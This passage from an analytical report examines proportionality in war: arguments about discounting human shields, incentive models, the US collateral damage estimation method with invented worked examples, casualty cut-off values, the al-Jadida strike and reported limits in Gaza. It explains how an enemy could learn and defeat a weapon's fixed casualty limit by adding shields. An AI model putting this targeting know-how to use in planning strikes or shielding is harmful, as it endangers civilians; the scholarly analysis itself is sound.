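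In *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2014), Michael Gross argues that people who volunteer as shields take an active part in the conflict and lose their immunity, so they are useless as shields. People who keep their immunity have usually been forced into the role or do not know about it, so they have not consented. Gross tries to resolve this paradox by comparing shields to conscripts. A state fighting a just war may compel individuals to serve if the public accepts conscription, the burden falls fairly and the penalty for refusing is not extreme. He thinks a guerrilla movement with a just cause could conscript civilian shields on similar terms if it protected minors and used shields only where they would deter an attack.

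Dunlap, in *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* (2017), finds support here for his comparison of coerced shields to conscripts. But an army may shoot at conscripts because they belong to the forces fighting it, whether or not they agreed to serve. Public support for conscription might give a movement some authority over its own people, but it does not make an unarmed person in a stairwell a soldier or show that they accepted the risk.

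### What a discount does to the number of shields

The strategic argument is that if the presence of shields stops attacks, fighters will keep using them and more civilians will end up in danger. This argument does not depend on what shields deserve. Dunlap gives the example of Manbij, in northern Syria, which Islamic State fighters left in 2016 in a convoy of about 500 vehicles with civilians among them. The Pentagon said it held fire for fear of hitting civilians. Several hundred fighters escaped with their weapons and were free to kill people elsewhere.

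Haque, in *Human Shields and Proportionality* (2015), answers that the ordinary proportionality test already counts those future victims. A commander weighs the civilians in the convoy against the civilians and soldiers whom the fighters would otherwise kill, and may attack if the second group outweighs the first. On this view, the decision at Manbij may have been a mistake, but correcting it would not require giving shields less weight.

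A hypothetical example illustrates how a discount affects the enemy. Suppose a weapon may strike a command post if the weighted death toll is no more than ten. The strike would kill six bystanders who live nearby and any shields the defender adds. If each of *n* shields has weight *w*, the weapon may fire as long as 6 + *wn* is no more than 10.

| Weight of each shield | Shields needed to block the strike | Most people a permitted strike could kill |
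|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 10 |
| Half | 9 | 14 |
| Quarter | 17 | 22 |
| Zero | No number is enough | No upper limit |

Whether the discount deters shielding depends on how much shields cost the defender. Suppose the command post is worth 100 units to the defender and each shield costs 15 to capture, guard and feed. At full weight, the defender needs five shields, which cost 75, so using them is worthwhile. At half weight, the defender needs nine, which would cost 135, so it gives up and the discount keeps five people out of danger. But if each shield costs only 2, the total rises from 10 to 18, still far less than the post is worth, so the defender brings nine people there instead of five.

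If a defender can find only seven people to use as shields, counting them at full weight blocks the strike and nobody dies. At half weight, the total is nine and a half, so the weapon fires and thirteen people die.

Haque gives a reason to think that using shields usually takes few resources. Hostages need guards and food, but most involuntary shields are not hostages. A fighter who hides in an apartment block or fires rockets from a schoolyard needs almost nothing extra to use the people nearby as shields, so even a small expected benefit makes it worthwhile. If this is right, a partial discount would mostly have the bad effect in the example, at least where defenders can easily add more people. Haque would rather make shielding less attractive by punishing the people who do it.

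Artz would avoid the problem by never letting shields stop an attack. She cites a finding from behavioural psychology that people persist longer in behaviour that is rewarded occasionally than in behaviour that is rewarded reliably, as when gamblers keep playing a slot machine that rarely pays. In her view, armies encourage continued shielding by holding fire only some of the time. She proposes that they always attack the shielded target, while still taking precautions and using precise weapons to spare people where they can.

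Artz admits that she expects an initial "extinction burst", in which fighters respond to the new policy by using more shields, more often, and perhaps choosing children because they deter attackers best. The policy would work only if every army kept to it throughout. Her evidence comes from research on individual learning, which is a weak basis for predicting how an armed group would respond over years of war. To make the proposal fit the proportionality rule, she counts the future safety of all civilians as a military advantage that always outweighs the deaths of the present shields, which means that no number of shields could make an attack disproportionate.

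Even giving shields no weight might not remove the incentive to use them. Dorf on Law's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014) points out that many countries would still hold back for moral or public-relations reasons. Fighters who use shields may also benefit when the attack goes ahead. The GCSP describes shielding as a dilemma in which the attacker is worse off whether it attacks or refrains, since civilian deaths can reduce its support even when they are lawful. An enemy's greater willingness to cause those deaths would not deter a group that wants them for propaganda.

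Lazar thinks the incentive argument is wrong even if its prediction is correct. Proportionality permits some harm to innocent people as a side effect of attacking a legitimate target. If an attacker justifies the deaths of shields by their effect on future fighters, those deaths become a means of deterrence, which is much harder to defend. His objection is strongest against counting deterrence as part of the military advantage. A supporter of the incentive argument could say that the strike still aims to destroy the command post and that deterrence is a welcome result. But if the strike would be excessive without the deterrent effect, the attacker is relying on the shields' deaths to justify it.

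The political scientist Macartan Humphreys models these incentives in *Human shields* (2026), a set of slides on work in progress. Rebels choose what share of their fighters to hide among civilians, and the state then decides whether to use force there. The state attacks only if the share of hidden fighters exceeds θ/*k*, where θ is how much the state dislikes using force in populated areas and *k* is how effectively that force kills the fighters hiding there. If θ is 0.3 and *k* is 0.6, the threshold is one half. Rebels who know this hide exactly half their fighters, and the state does not attack.

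If the state cared half as much, θ would fall to 0.15 and the rebels would hide only a quarter of their fighters. This result supports the incentive argument, but the command post example went against it when shields were easy for the defender to add. The two examples differ in what the defender controls. In Humphreys' model, rebels move fighters into a civilian population, and each additional fighter makes an attack more attractive. In the command post example, the target stays where it is and the defender adds civilians until an attack is no longer allowed. Real groups can do both, so a discount might reduce one kind of shielding and increase the other.

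Humphreys' result also depends on the rebels knowing the threshold. When the rebels and the public are unsure how much the state cares about civilians, attacks occur in the model, and he conjectures that reducing the penalty for killing civilians would in that case increase violence. He has not tested the model against data.

For some targets, the weight given to shields matters little. Gross argues that shielding works only when fighters can gather many civilians around a target of limited value, such as an arms depot or a mid-level headquarters. He doubts that shields would ever protect a missile launcher that is ready to fire.

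### When the enemy knows the rule

An enemy can learn a rule that is fixed in software. Suppose the weapon in the example gives everyone full weight. Over several weeks, the enemy sees it strike command posts with eight, nine and ten people at risk, but never one with eleven. The enemy can work out the limit without seeing any code, and can then protect any similar post by raising the number of people at risk to eleven. Every weapon with the same software will respond the same way until someone changes the limit.

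Officers who judge each case are harder to exploit than a program with a fixed limit. Five shields might stop one officer but not another, so the enemy has to bring extra people or risk a strike. An officer may also notice that five strangers appear at every command post, and decide to wait or send ground troops. A program that only checks the total would keep holding fire. This argument is based on how fixed limits work, not on documented cases of an enemy exploiting one in a weapon's software.

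Enemies can learn human habits too. The fighters at Manbij expected American pilots to hold back without having to study a program. If Artz is right about occasional rewards, the inconsistency of human officers is part of the problem, and software could at least be consistent. But consistency would discourage shielding only if the rule gave shields no weight. A known limit that counts everyone in full would work like Artz's drinks machine, reliably rewarding the defender for the fifth shield.

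The better argument for a known rule comes from Humphreys' model, in which attacks happen because rebels are uncertain about the state. In the model, rebels who know the threshold keep just enough civilians nearby to prevent an attack, and no civilians die. A predictable weapon might therefore kill fewer civilians, even though fighters would put more of them at risk. Whether fewer deaths justify the added risk is a moral question, and the benefit would disappear if the two sides counted differently. For example, if the threshold were ten, the weapon would fire if it detected nine people where the defender believed there were eleven.

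A designer could make the limit harder to learn by varying it at random. That would restore the uncertainty that causes deaths in the model, and would leave the lives of people in identical situations to chance. Tying the limit to the expected military advantage, as the law already requires, would make more sense. The enemy would then have to guess how highly the attacker valued each target. But someone would have to specify how to convert that value into a limit, and an enemy might learn that too with enough observations.

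### Who gets called a shield

All these arguments assume that someone can identify the shields. But in Gordon and Perugini's newspaper survey, most of the articles (731) applied the label to "proximate" shields, who had merely gone on living near the fighting. Another 272 were about involuntary shields and 65 about voluntary ones.

Gordon and Perugini argue that this use of the label has no natural limit. Someone who stands on a roof is a shield in one place and for a certain time, but an official can call everyone in a city a shield for as long as the battle lasts. Gordon and Perugini describe an invented case, based on real ones, in which outsiders accuse an armed group of a few hundred fighters of using tens of thousands of people as shields. In this case, the evidence that the group used shields is overwhelming, but the number is absurd. Their earlier article, *The Politics of Human Shielding*,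 examines how the Israeli military used the concept in infographics it spread on social media during the 2014 Gaza war.

If shields are given less weight, labelling people as shields directly affects the proportionality calculation. Suppose a strike would kill twelve residents and the limit is ten, so the strike is forbidden. If someone reclassifies the residents as shields with half weight, the total falls to six and the strike is allowed, although nothing in the building has changed. When shields have full weight, the label does not affect the total, so a designer does not need to build a system that can apply it.

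The critique does not show that accusations of shielding are generally false. Artz cites a 2012 UN report that Syrian government forces made children stand at the windows of a bus carrying military personnel to a raid on the children's own village. An army could guard against abuse by giving shields less weight only when it had proof like this. But the clearest proof will often be proof of coercion, so the army would be giving less weight to people who plainly had not consented.

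Assumptions about gender also affect who looks like a shield. Kinsella (2017), in *Gender and Human Shielding*, discusses an Afghan general, Mohaidin Ghori, who said in 2010 that Taliban fighters had put women and children on rooftops and fired from behind them. He could hold his fire or advance much more slowly. Kinsella points out that "women and children" here stands for civilians in general, although it is unclear whether fighters use them as shields more often than men. Observers who expect civilians to be women or children may be slower to recognise that a man on the same roof is a civilian.

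The same expectation can work against women who act on their own initiative. In 2006 Mona Abu Jasir answered a call for women to help fighters besieged in a mosque in Gaza. She and the others went unarmed to shield the men inside. Soldiers shot and wounded her as she walked towards the mosque. Kinsella notes that under the ICRC's test she may not have been directly participating in hostilities, because walking there did not necessarily cause direct harm to the soldiers' operation. Kinsella argues that when Abu Jasir acted to protect others, she no longer matched the image of a passive woman that made her recognisable as a civilian. A model that learned to identify shields from soldiers' decisions could also learn to treat passivity as a sign that a woman is a civilian.

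## Casualty estimates and numerical limits in military targeting

Armed forces already quantify part of the proportionality judgment. Before many air strikes, US analysts use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. For years, commanders in Iraq and Syria compared this prediction with a casualty cut-off value, above which they needed approval from someone more senior. Anyone writing a proportionality rule for a machine would probably start with these two numbers, although the estimate does not measure the military advantage that must be weighed against civilian harm, and the cut-off value did not determine whether a strike was lawful.

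### From a radius to a casualty estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces, describes the method step by step. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a revised edition from July 2024, but the five-day course still teaches the same five levels. Schools in Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands use the same course materials.

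An analyst draws a hazard area around a positively identified target. If the area contains no civilians or civilian buildings, the estimate is "low" and the procedure supports a strike under that level's restrictions. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, which narrows the choice of weapons and usually shrinks the hazard area.

The size of the area depends on the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance at which the danger to civilians falls to a level the military accepts. The radius includes an allowance for error, because a bomb can miss its aim point and the target's coordinates can be slightly wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aim point, and 90 per cent of targets are within 8 metres of their recorded position. The combined error is √(6² + 8²), or 10 metres, which is added to the reach of the blast and fragments.

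| Level | What the analyst assumes | Accepted risk at the edge of the hazard area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to a person in the open |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of a general type | The same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | The same |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | A 1 per cent threshold for structural damage to nearby buildings |
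| 5 | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | None, because the analyst now counts expected casualties |

Engineers can measure how far fragments fly, but accepting a risk of just under one in ten is a judgment. Civilians may therefore still be hurt when the estimate is "low". The estimate also depends on assumptions about where people are. Level 4 assumes civilians are indoors, where the main danger is that the building collapses on them. If the analyst knows of a place near the target where civilians gather outdoors, such as a park, the estimate moves to Level 5.

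Some targets need a Level 5 estimate whatever the radius, including "dual-use" facilities, which serve both a military and a civilian purpose. The apartment building with the rocket launcher on its roof would probably count as dual-use, so the analyst would have to estimate casualties among the residents even if the bomb could not harm anyone next door.

At Level 5, the analyst applies this formula to each affected building or outdoor area:

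casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The population figures come from regional tables that list typical densities for homes, schools, shops and other places during the day, at night and during special events such as religious holidays. If analysts have better information about a particular building, they use that instead. The casualty factor, which is either 1 or 0.25, is the share of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties. For people inside a neighbouring building, it is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

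### A worked example

Suppose fighters store rockets in a detached workshop and have forced three people to stay there as shields. An apartment block and a school stand nearby. The figures below are invented.

| Who is at risk | Affected floor area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Day estimate | Night estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment residents | 1,500 | 2 / 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
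| People in the school | 2,000 | 20 / 0 | 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| Coerced shields | – | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 16 | 9 |

The 1,500 square feet is a quarter of the floor area of a three-storey block measuring 50 feet by 40. The analyst judges by eye what fraction of each building the radius covers and rounds it to the nearest 5 per cent. If the casualty cut-off value were ten, only the daytime estimate would exceed it, so the analyst would add the restriction "Night attack only".

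A small change in the aim point can greatly change the estimate. If the aim point moved slightly and the inner half of the radius touched a corner of the school, the school's casualty factor would jump from 0.25 to 1. Its daytime estimate would rise from 10 to 40 and the total from 16 to 46, although the real danger to the children would have changed much less. A person looking at the map might notice this and distrust the total, but that check would be missing if a program passed the total straight to a firing rule.

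The total of nine may include injuries as well as deaths, because the instruction counts injured people as casualties. News reports usually describe the limits in terms of deaths, so a designer would need to know whether a given limit also covers injuries.

### Which shields enter the total

The instruction classifies voluntary shields as direct participants in hostilities, so the analyst leaves them out of the casualty estimate. Shields the enemy forced or tricked into being there count in full if no change of weapon or aim point can keep them out of danger. So do shields whose status is unknown. This matches Schmitt's position on who counts, including his presumption in cases of doubt.

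The formula does not give shields partial weight. When the Joint Chiefs issued this edition in December 2015, a commander could receive a casualty total that included coerced shields, even though the Pentagon's legal manual seemed to leave them out of the proportionality judgment.

The instruction recommends separating volunteers from coerced shields by "pattern of life" analysis, which means watching people's movements and routines over time. This can show that someone arrives every morning and leaves every evening, which may suggest a volunteer, but it can't show whether fighters have threatened that person's family. Many cases therefore depend on the default for unknown status, which protects only the people the analyst knows about.

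### What the estimate leaves out

The instruction lists five basic questions for any strike, and the last includes whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The formula has no entry for military advantage, so the instruction leaves that question to the commander. It warns that the estimated values are not "ground truth" and that other factors, such as the mission or the danger to friendly troops, may outweigh them. It also says that the estimate should not be the only reason to delay or prevent a strike on a lawful target. Similarly, CICDE (2014), a publication of France's joint doctrine centre, describes estimation as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

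The estimate also leaves out some civilian harm. Analysts assume that the weapon works as designed. They count people driving or walking past only if they can predict with reasonable certainty that those people will be there. They exclude secondary explosions, which occur when a strike sets off fuel or munitions at the target, because nobody can consistently predict the damage. In the worked example, the target is a store full of rockets, and the estimate of nine excludes any harm from those rockets exploding.

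This happened on a large scale in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, when a strike on an Islamic State bomb factory caused an explosion that one survivor thought was a nuclear bomb. The Intercept (2022) published emails in which the chief of targets at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, defended the casualty estimate as "perfectly accurate" and pointed out that the method does not account for secondary explosions. His staff had probably followed the procedure, but it left out one of the most obvious dangers of striking a bomb factory.

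The same official wrote that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable". Such reworking can serve the procedure's purpose, since trying smaller warheads and different fuzes protects the neighbours, but it can also become a search for any plan that produces an acceptable number. The emails do not show which the staff were doing. In either case, they could reduce only the harm that the formula measured, which is a version of the specification problem with people doing the optimising.

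An estimate can also be correct for the wrong target. A footnote in the instruction, citing feedback from operations, attributes most collateral damage incidents to target misidentification. If a family's car is mistaken for a commander's, the analyst may correctly predict no bystander casualties, but the strike would still kill everyone in the car.

### What a casualty cut-off value decides

Under the 2015 instruction, the casualty cut-off value determined who could approve a strike. The president or the secretary of defense set it for a particular operation, usually in the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire. If they gave no figure, the regional commander could set one. The commander on the spot could approve a strike if the casualty estimate was at or below the value. Strikes with higher estimates needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president,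 unless they had delegated the decision.

The cut-off does not determine whether a strike is lawful. If the workshop in the example held only a few rusted rockets that nobody could fire, nine civilian casualties might well be excessive, although the limit was ten. Destroying the same workshop by day, with sixteen expected casualties, might be proportionate if the fighters were about to fire the rockets into a crowded town. The cut-off also does not replace the duty to take precautions.

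Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that these limits began with a missed chance to strike. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. Gersten, who ran the drone operations cell, believed the four people with Omar were bodyguards. A military lawyer said nobody could prove they were not civilians, and Omar drove away. Central Command later held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could strike when four possible civilians were present.

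In Gersten's account, the number was meant to free commanders from objections as much as to restrain them. With a limit of six, nobody had to settle the hard question of whether the four men were bodyguards. That saves time, but it allows a commander to strike without deciding whether the four deaths would be justified.

### Changing limits in Iraq and Syria

According to Defense Daily, the limit was 30 civilian casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against Islamic State, it was zero for most targets but varied with the target's importance. Gersten said the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

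BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reported that an official inquiry into a strike at Hatra, Iraq, found that the strike had violated the standard "NCV = 0", where NCV stands for non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) said zero meant that forces could hit a target "with no chance of civilians being killed". The procedure cannot guarantee this, because it leaves out unpredictable passers-by and accepts some risk even when the estimate is low.

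In 2016 the coalition loosened its rules on strikes that might kill civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the commander of the Iraq and Syria task force, or a deputy, could now make the decision on these strikes, which the head of Central Command had previously made. A Pentagon spokesman said the standards for avoiding civilian casualties had not changed and that delegation made the force "faster and more agile". Moving the decision to a lower rank does not alter the law, so his statement is consistent in a narrow sense, but officers closer to the fighting may weigh the same strike differently.

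Reports disagree about the numbers in that period. Forces News relayed a newspaper's interviews with six unnamed Pentagon officials, who described a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. The scale allowed up to ten civilian casualties in some areas, and the riskiest strikes needed White House approval. Defense Daily dates the loosening to the end of 2016. Both reports could be partly right if the usual limit remained zero while some areas had exceptions.

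Gersten also said that when a strike exceeded the limit, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 casualties. He said Austin agreed every time and told him to do what he thought best. If so, the limit required Gersten to ask but never prevented one of these strikes. It may still have prevented others if officers did not bother to call about weaker cases, but strikes that nobody proposed leave no record.

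The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "to be either effective or useful". The last step of the 2015 procedure, comparison with a cut-off, is therefore past practice.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a limit forces commanders to discuss what level of civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. His claim is plausible, but the limits rose as the coalition moved into battles for large cities, where civilian deaths would probably have increased anyway. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

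### The house in al-Jadida

On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi special forces were advancing into al-Jadida, an Islamic State-held district of west Mosul. The US-led coalition dropped one 500-pound bomb on a house to stop two snipers who, according to the coalition, were firing from its second floor. The house collapsed on the people sheltering inside.

Matthew Isler, the US Air Force brigadier general who investigated the strike, gave the official account in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017). He counted 101 civilians dead in the house and four next door. Witnesses and news outlets reported another 36 people who may have been there, but he found too little evidence to say what had happened to them.

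The officer who approved the strike chose a bomb with a delayed fuze and expected its effects to stay on the second floor. Later engineering analysis found that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. Isler concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the house, and that these had more than four times the bomb's explosive weight. Coalition specialists found residues that did not match the bomb, and a crater at the back of the house, away from where the bomb had entered.

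Nobody in the chain of approval knew about the civilians. Islamic State had expelled families from their homes nearby, and a well-known neighbour had invited them to shelter in his house. Iraqi soldiers had the building in view for three days but did not see them go in. Defense Daily adds that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the two days before the strike. It also reports that Central Command had received contradictory information beforehand about whether the risk to civilians was high. This weakens Isler's statement that the approving officer "could not have predicted" that civilians were present.

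A standard population table would not have helped much. If the house had 3,000 square feet of floor space and the table gave four people per 1,000 square feet at that hour (both figures are invented), the analyst would have expected twelve people. The tables describe how people normally live, but in a battle many families may crowd into the one house that seems safe.

Isler wrote that if the approving officer had known how many civilians were inside, he "would not have approved the engagement". On this account, the officer weighed harm against advantage sensibly but had the wrong information. An autonomous weapon with the same information would also have fired, however well its designers had specified the meaning of "excessive".

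Others disputed almost every part of the official account. In the first days, the Iraqi military said the walls had been booby-trapped and there was no hole to indicate an air strike. The Los Angeles Times (2017) quoted an Iraqi civil defence officer at the scene as saying that "everything was from an airstrike". Gibbons-Neff, in *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul*, noted that the Pentagon's final account conflicted with what the coalition's top officer had suggested 11 days after the strike.

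After the Pentagon published its findings, residents told the Associated Press that there had been no snipers in the house and no secondary explosions, according to Rudaw. Forces News' *US Air Strike Probe Findings Denied By Mosul Residents* reported the same denials. Rescue teams reported recovering more than 200 bodies from the area, but the fighting had also destroyed other houses, and the Pentagon had investigated only one strike.

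Each account implies a different failure. If there were no snipers, the coalition misidentified its target, and no casualty estimate could have corrected that. If there were snipers but no stored explosives, the prediction of the bomb's effects was badly wrong. If Isler is right, the main failures were not seeing the civilians and using a procedure that leaves out this kind of explosion. The residues and the separate crater support Isler on the explosives, but the coalition's specialists collected that evidence. Residents knew the street better than any investigator, though they may not have known what fighters had stored upstairs.

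It is also unclear whether the dead were human shields. Some witnesses told the Los Angeles Times that militants had used them as shields. Isler found that Islamic State fighters knew about the civilians and had warned a neighbour to leave, but he did not find that they had chosen the house because people were inside. He also wrote that the civilians "voluntarily sought refuge" there. Software that searched reports for evidence of voluntary shields could easily confuse this with volunteering to protect snipers. The estimation procedure would have counted the civilians in full either way.

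### Reported limits in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 raised similar questions on a much larger scale. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, within hours of the attack, the Israeli military had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on a wide range of targets. Its report drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier Gaza conflicts, the newspaper reported, officers could sometimes risk five civilian lives and only rarely ten or more. On a few occasions after October 2023, senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians. Starting in November 2023, the military tightened some of the rules.

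The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham had published a related account in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom a decision support system called Lavender had marked. According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

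The Israeli military denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said that its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. In reply to the New York Times, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had consistently followed the law.

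The reported limits and the military's reply do not necessarily contradict each other. A limit of 20 could have worked like an American cut-off value, with an officer still judging every strike below it, or as a standing permission, under which a strike with an estimate of 19 went ahead automatically. The order alone cannot show which it was. Records of strikes that officers rejected because the target did not justify ten deaths, although the limit allowed 20, would be better evidence. Many such refusals would show that officers were still making the judgment, while almost none would mean that the number had probably replaced it.

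The military has not made public the reasoning behind individual strikes, so its statement that officers assessed each one is hard to check. The officers who spoke to journalists chose to do so, mostly anonymously, and may have seen the worst parts of the system or only one unit's practice. Still, two news organisations reported similar figures, and the military acknowledged changing its rules, so limits of roughly this size probably existed. The evidence that officers stopped thinking about individual strikes is weaker because it depends more on a few people's descriptions of their own work.

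Both accounts also describe a crude way of estimating how many civilians were present. According to Abraham's sources, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived. The New York Times described a model that relied mainly on mobile phone use across a wider neighbourhood, rather than close surveillance of the building.

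This method could fail in the same way as a population table in al-Jadida. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a neighbourhood leaves but one family of ten stays and takes in fifteen relatives. The software's average for the neighbourhood could be right, but it would report five people in a house that held 25. A limit of 20 would then allow the strike, although an accurate count would have sent it to a more senior officer.

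The problem is worse when the target is misidentified. Abraham's sources said that a check of several hundred people had found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate, which the army considered good enough. For the other 10 per cent, killing the supposed militant would not bring the expected military advantage, yet the limit would still permit 15 or 20 civilian deaths. An officer might catch some of these errors by reviewing the intelligence carefully, but would catch fewer in 20 seconds.

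### Checking estimates against what happened

A casualty estimate is a prediction, so militaries can compare it with what happened, but they cannot do this for the judgment that a given number of deaths would be excessive. The US military appears to have made few such comparisons. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reported that a study for the Joint Staff called in 2010 for checking estimates against real outcomes, and that a follow-up repeated the call in 2018.

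A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that measuring how well an estimation tool reduces civilian casualties was generally impractical because so many other things affect the result. Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm did differ. They were partly discussing separate questions. Nobody knows what would have happened without the tool, so it is hard to show how many lives it has saved, but checking whether strikes with an estimate of zero killed anyone is much easier.

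Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, said that the military had not compared its casualty estimates with actual casualties in the more than 20 years he had worked on the subject. It had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015, he said, so it had no reliable count. When he helped select targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, his team used old census figures. He said that estimates can be too high as well as too low, so commanders may sometimes hold back when they could safely strike.

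Even a complete set of investigations would cover only the strikes that took place. If commanders mostly cancel strikes with high estimates, nobody learns whether those estimates were right. The strikes that go ahead will include a disproportionate share of cases where the analyst missed someone, because overlooking civilians lowers the estimate. A method could therefore be accurate on average across all proposed strikes and still underestimate deaths in the approved ones. Anyone who used these records to test an automated estimator would have to correct for this bias.

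## Experiments on how people make proportionality judgments

After collateral damage estimation, a commander must still weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. Researchers can test how consistently people do this by giving many of them the same description of an attack and comparing their answers. In the few such experiments, lawyers and officers mostly responded to legally relevant facts but disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths a target could justify.

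### Agreement on factors without agreement on numbers

In the most direct test, *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each, according to *Study Reveals*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works.

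The researchers judged the answers by three criteria. Convergence means that experts give similar answers to the same case. Sensitivity means that answers change when a relevant fact changes, so that a more valuable target justifies more deaths. Robustness means that answers resist bias. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract. They also did well on sensitivity, unlike the lay sample. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves.

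People can respond to the same factors and still disagree about numbers. In this invented example, three officers state the most civilian deaths they would accept for each of two targets.

| | Supply depot | Regional headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 1 | 3 |
| Officer B | 5 | 15 |
| Officer C | 40 | 120 |

All three think the headquarters justifies three times as many deaths as the depot. But if a strike on the headquarters would kill ten civilians, A would refuse it and the other two would approve. All three would approve a strike that would kill two people and refuse one that would kill 200. How much such disagreement matters in war depends on how many real strikes fall in the disputed range.

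Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing number as the coefficient *k* in *N* = *kV*, where *V* is the military value of a target and *N* is the number of deaths it can justify. Nobody can say what *k* should be. He and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't". If the three officers value the targets equally, C's *k* is forty times A's.

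Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers. The philosopher Daniel Statman, another of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the Israelis were far less tolerant of such deaths than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the sample were American. The finding also comes from a pre-2020 questionnaire, so it is weak evidence about the limits Israeli officers applied in Gaza after October 2023.

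A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), argues that this much disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance. It suggests looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character rather than from rules or results. One might then ask whether a commander took civilian lives as seriously as a good officer should, and there need not be a single correct number. This could help educate officers, but engineers could not use it as a specification. A weapon has no character to assess, so the question would have to be about the people who set its limits.

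Amichai Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security and democracy, argued instead that since experts cannot agree on a number, the rule should focus on what a force does before it decides to attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. An investigator does not need to know the right number to check whether staff looked for civilians or considered a smaller bomb. But following a process does not guarantee an acceptable result, as the strike on the bomb factory in Hawija suggests. Officer C could complete every required step and still accept 120 deaths where Officer A would accept three.

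### Which facts change people's minds

An earlier experiment tested how individual facts affect proportionality judgments. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them master's students in law, to assess a plan to kill particular suspected terrorists (a targeted killing). Each person read one of 16 versions of the plan, which combined four descriptions of its aim with four of the risk to people's rights. The table shows how each successive change affected the probability that someone would call the plan proportionate.

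| Change to the plan | Effect in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents an attack instead of punishing a past one | +20.0 | Yes |
| The attack it prevents would be severe | −1.2 | No |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 | No |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 | Borderline |
| Their car is outside the city, away from most bystanders | +23.7 | Yes |
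| They are on a motorcycle, so fewer passengers are at risk | +1.9 | No |

The experts responded to the risk to bystanders and to the purpose of the operation. Surprisingly, the severity of the attack they could prevent made no detectable difference, even though it is closely tied to military advantage. The researchers suggest that the wording or the sample size may explain this. Only about 83 people read each description of the aim, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

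Respondents' political views also strongly predicted their judgments. They placed themselves on a scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel largely reflects how hawkish people are about the Arab-Israeli conflict. The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves processed the facts differently. The two groups seem to have started from different positions but, when the facts changed, moved in the same direction, like the three officers in the invented example.

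The result was similar whether the researchers looked only at the final balance of harm and benefit or also required the plan to pass earlier legal tests, such as whether a less harmful method existed. This is evidence against the idea that a more structured procedure will remove political differences.

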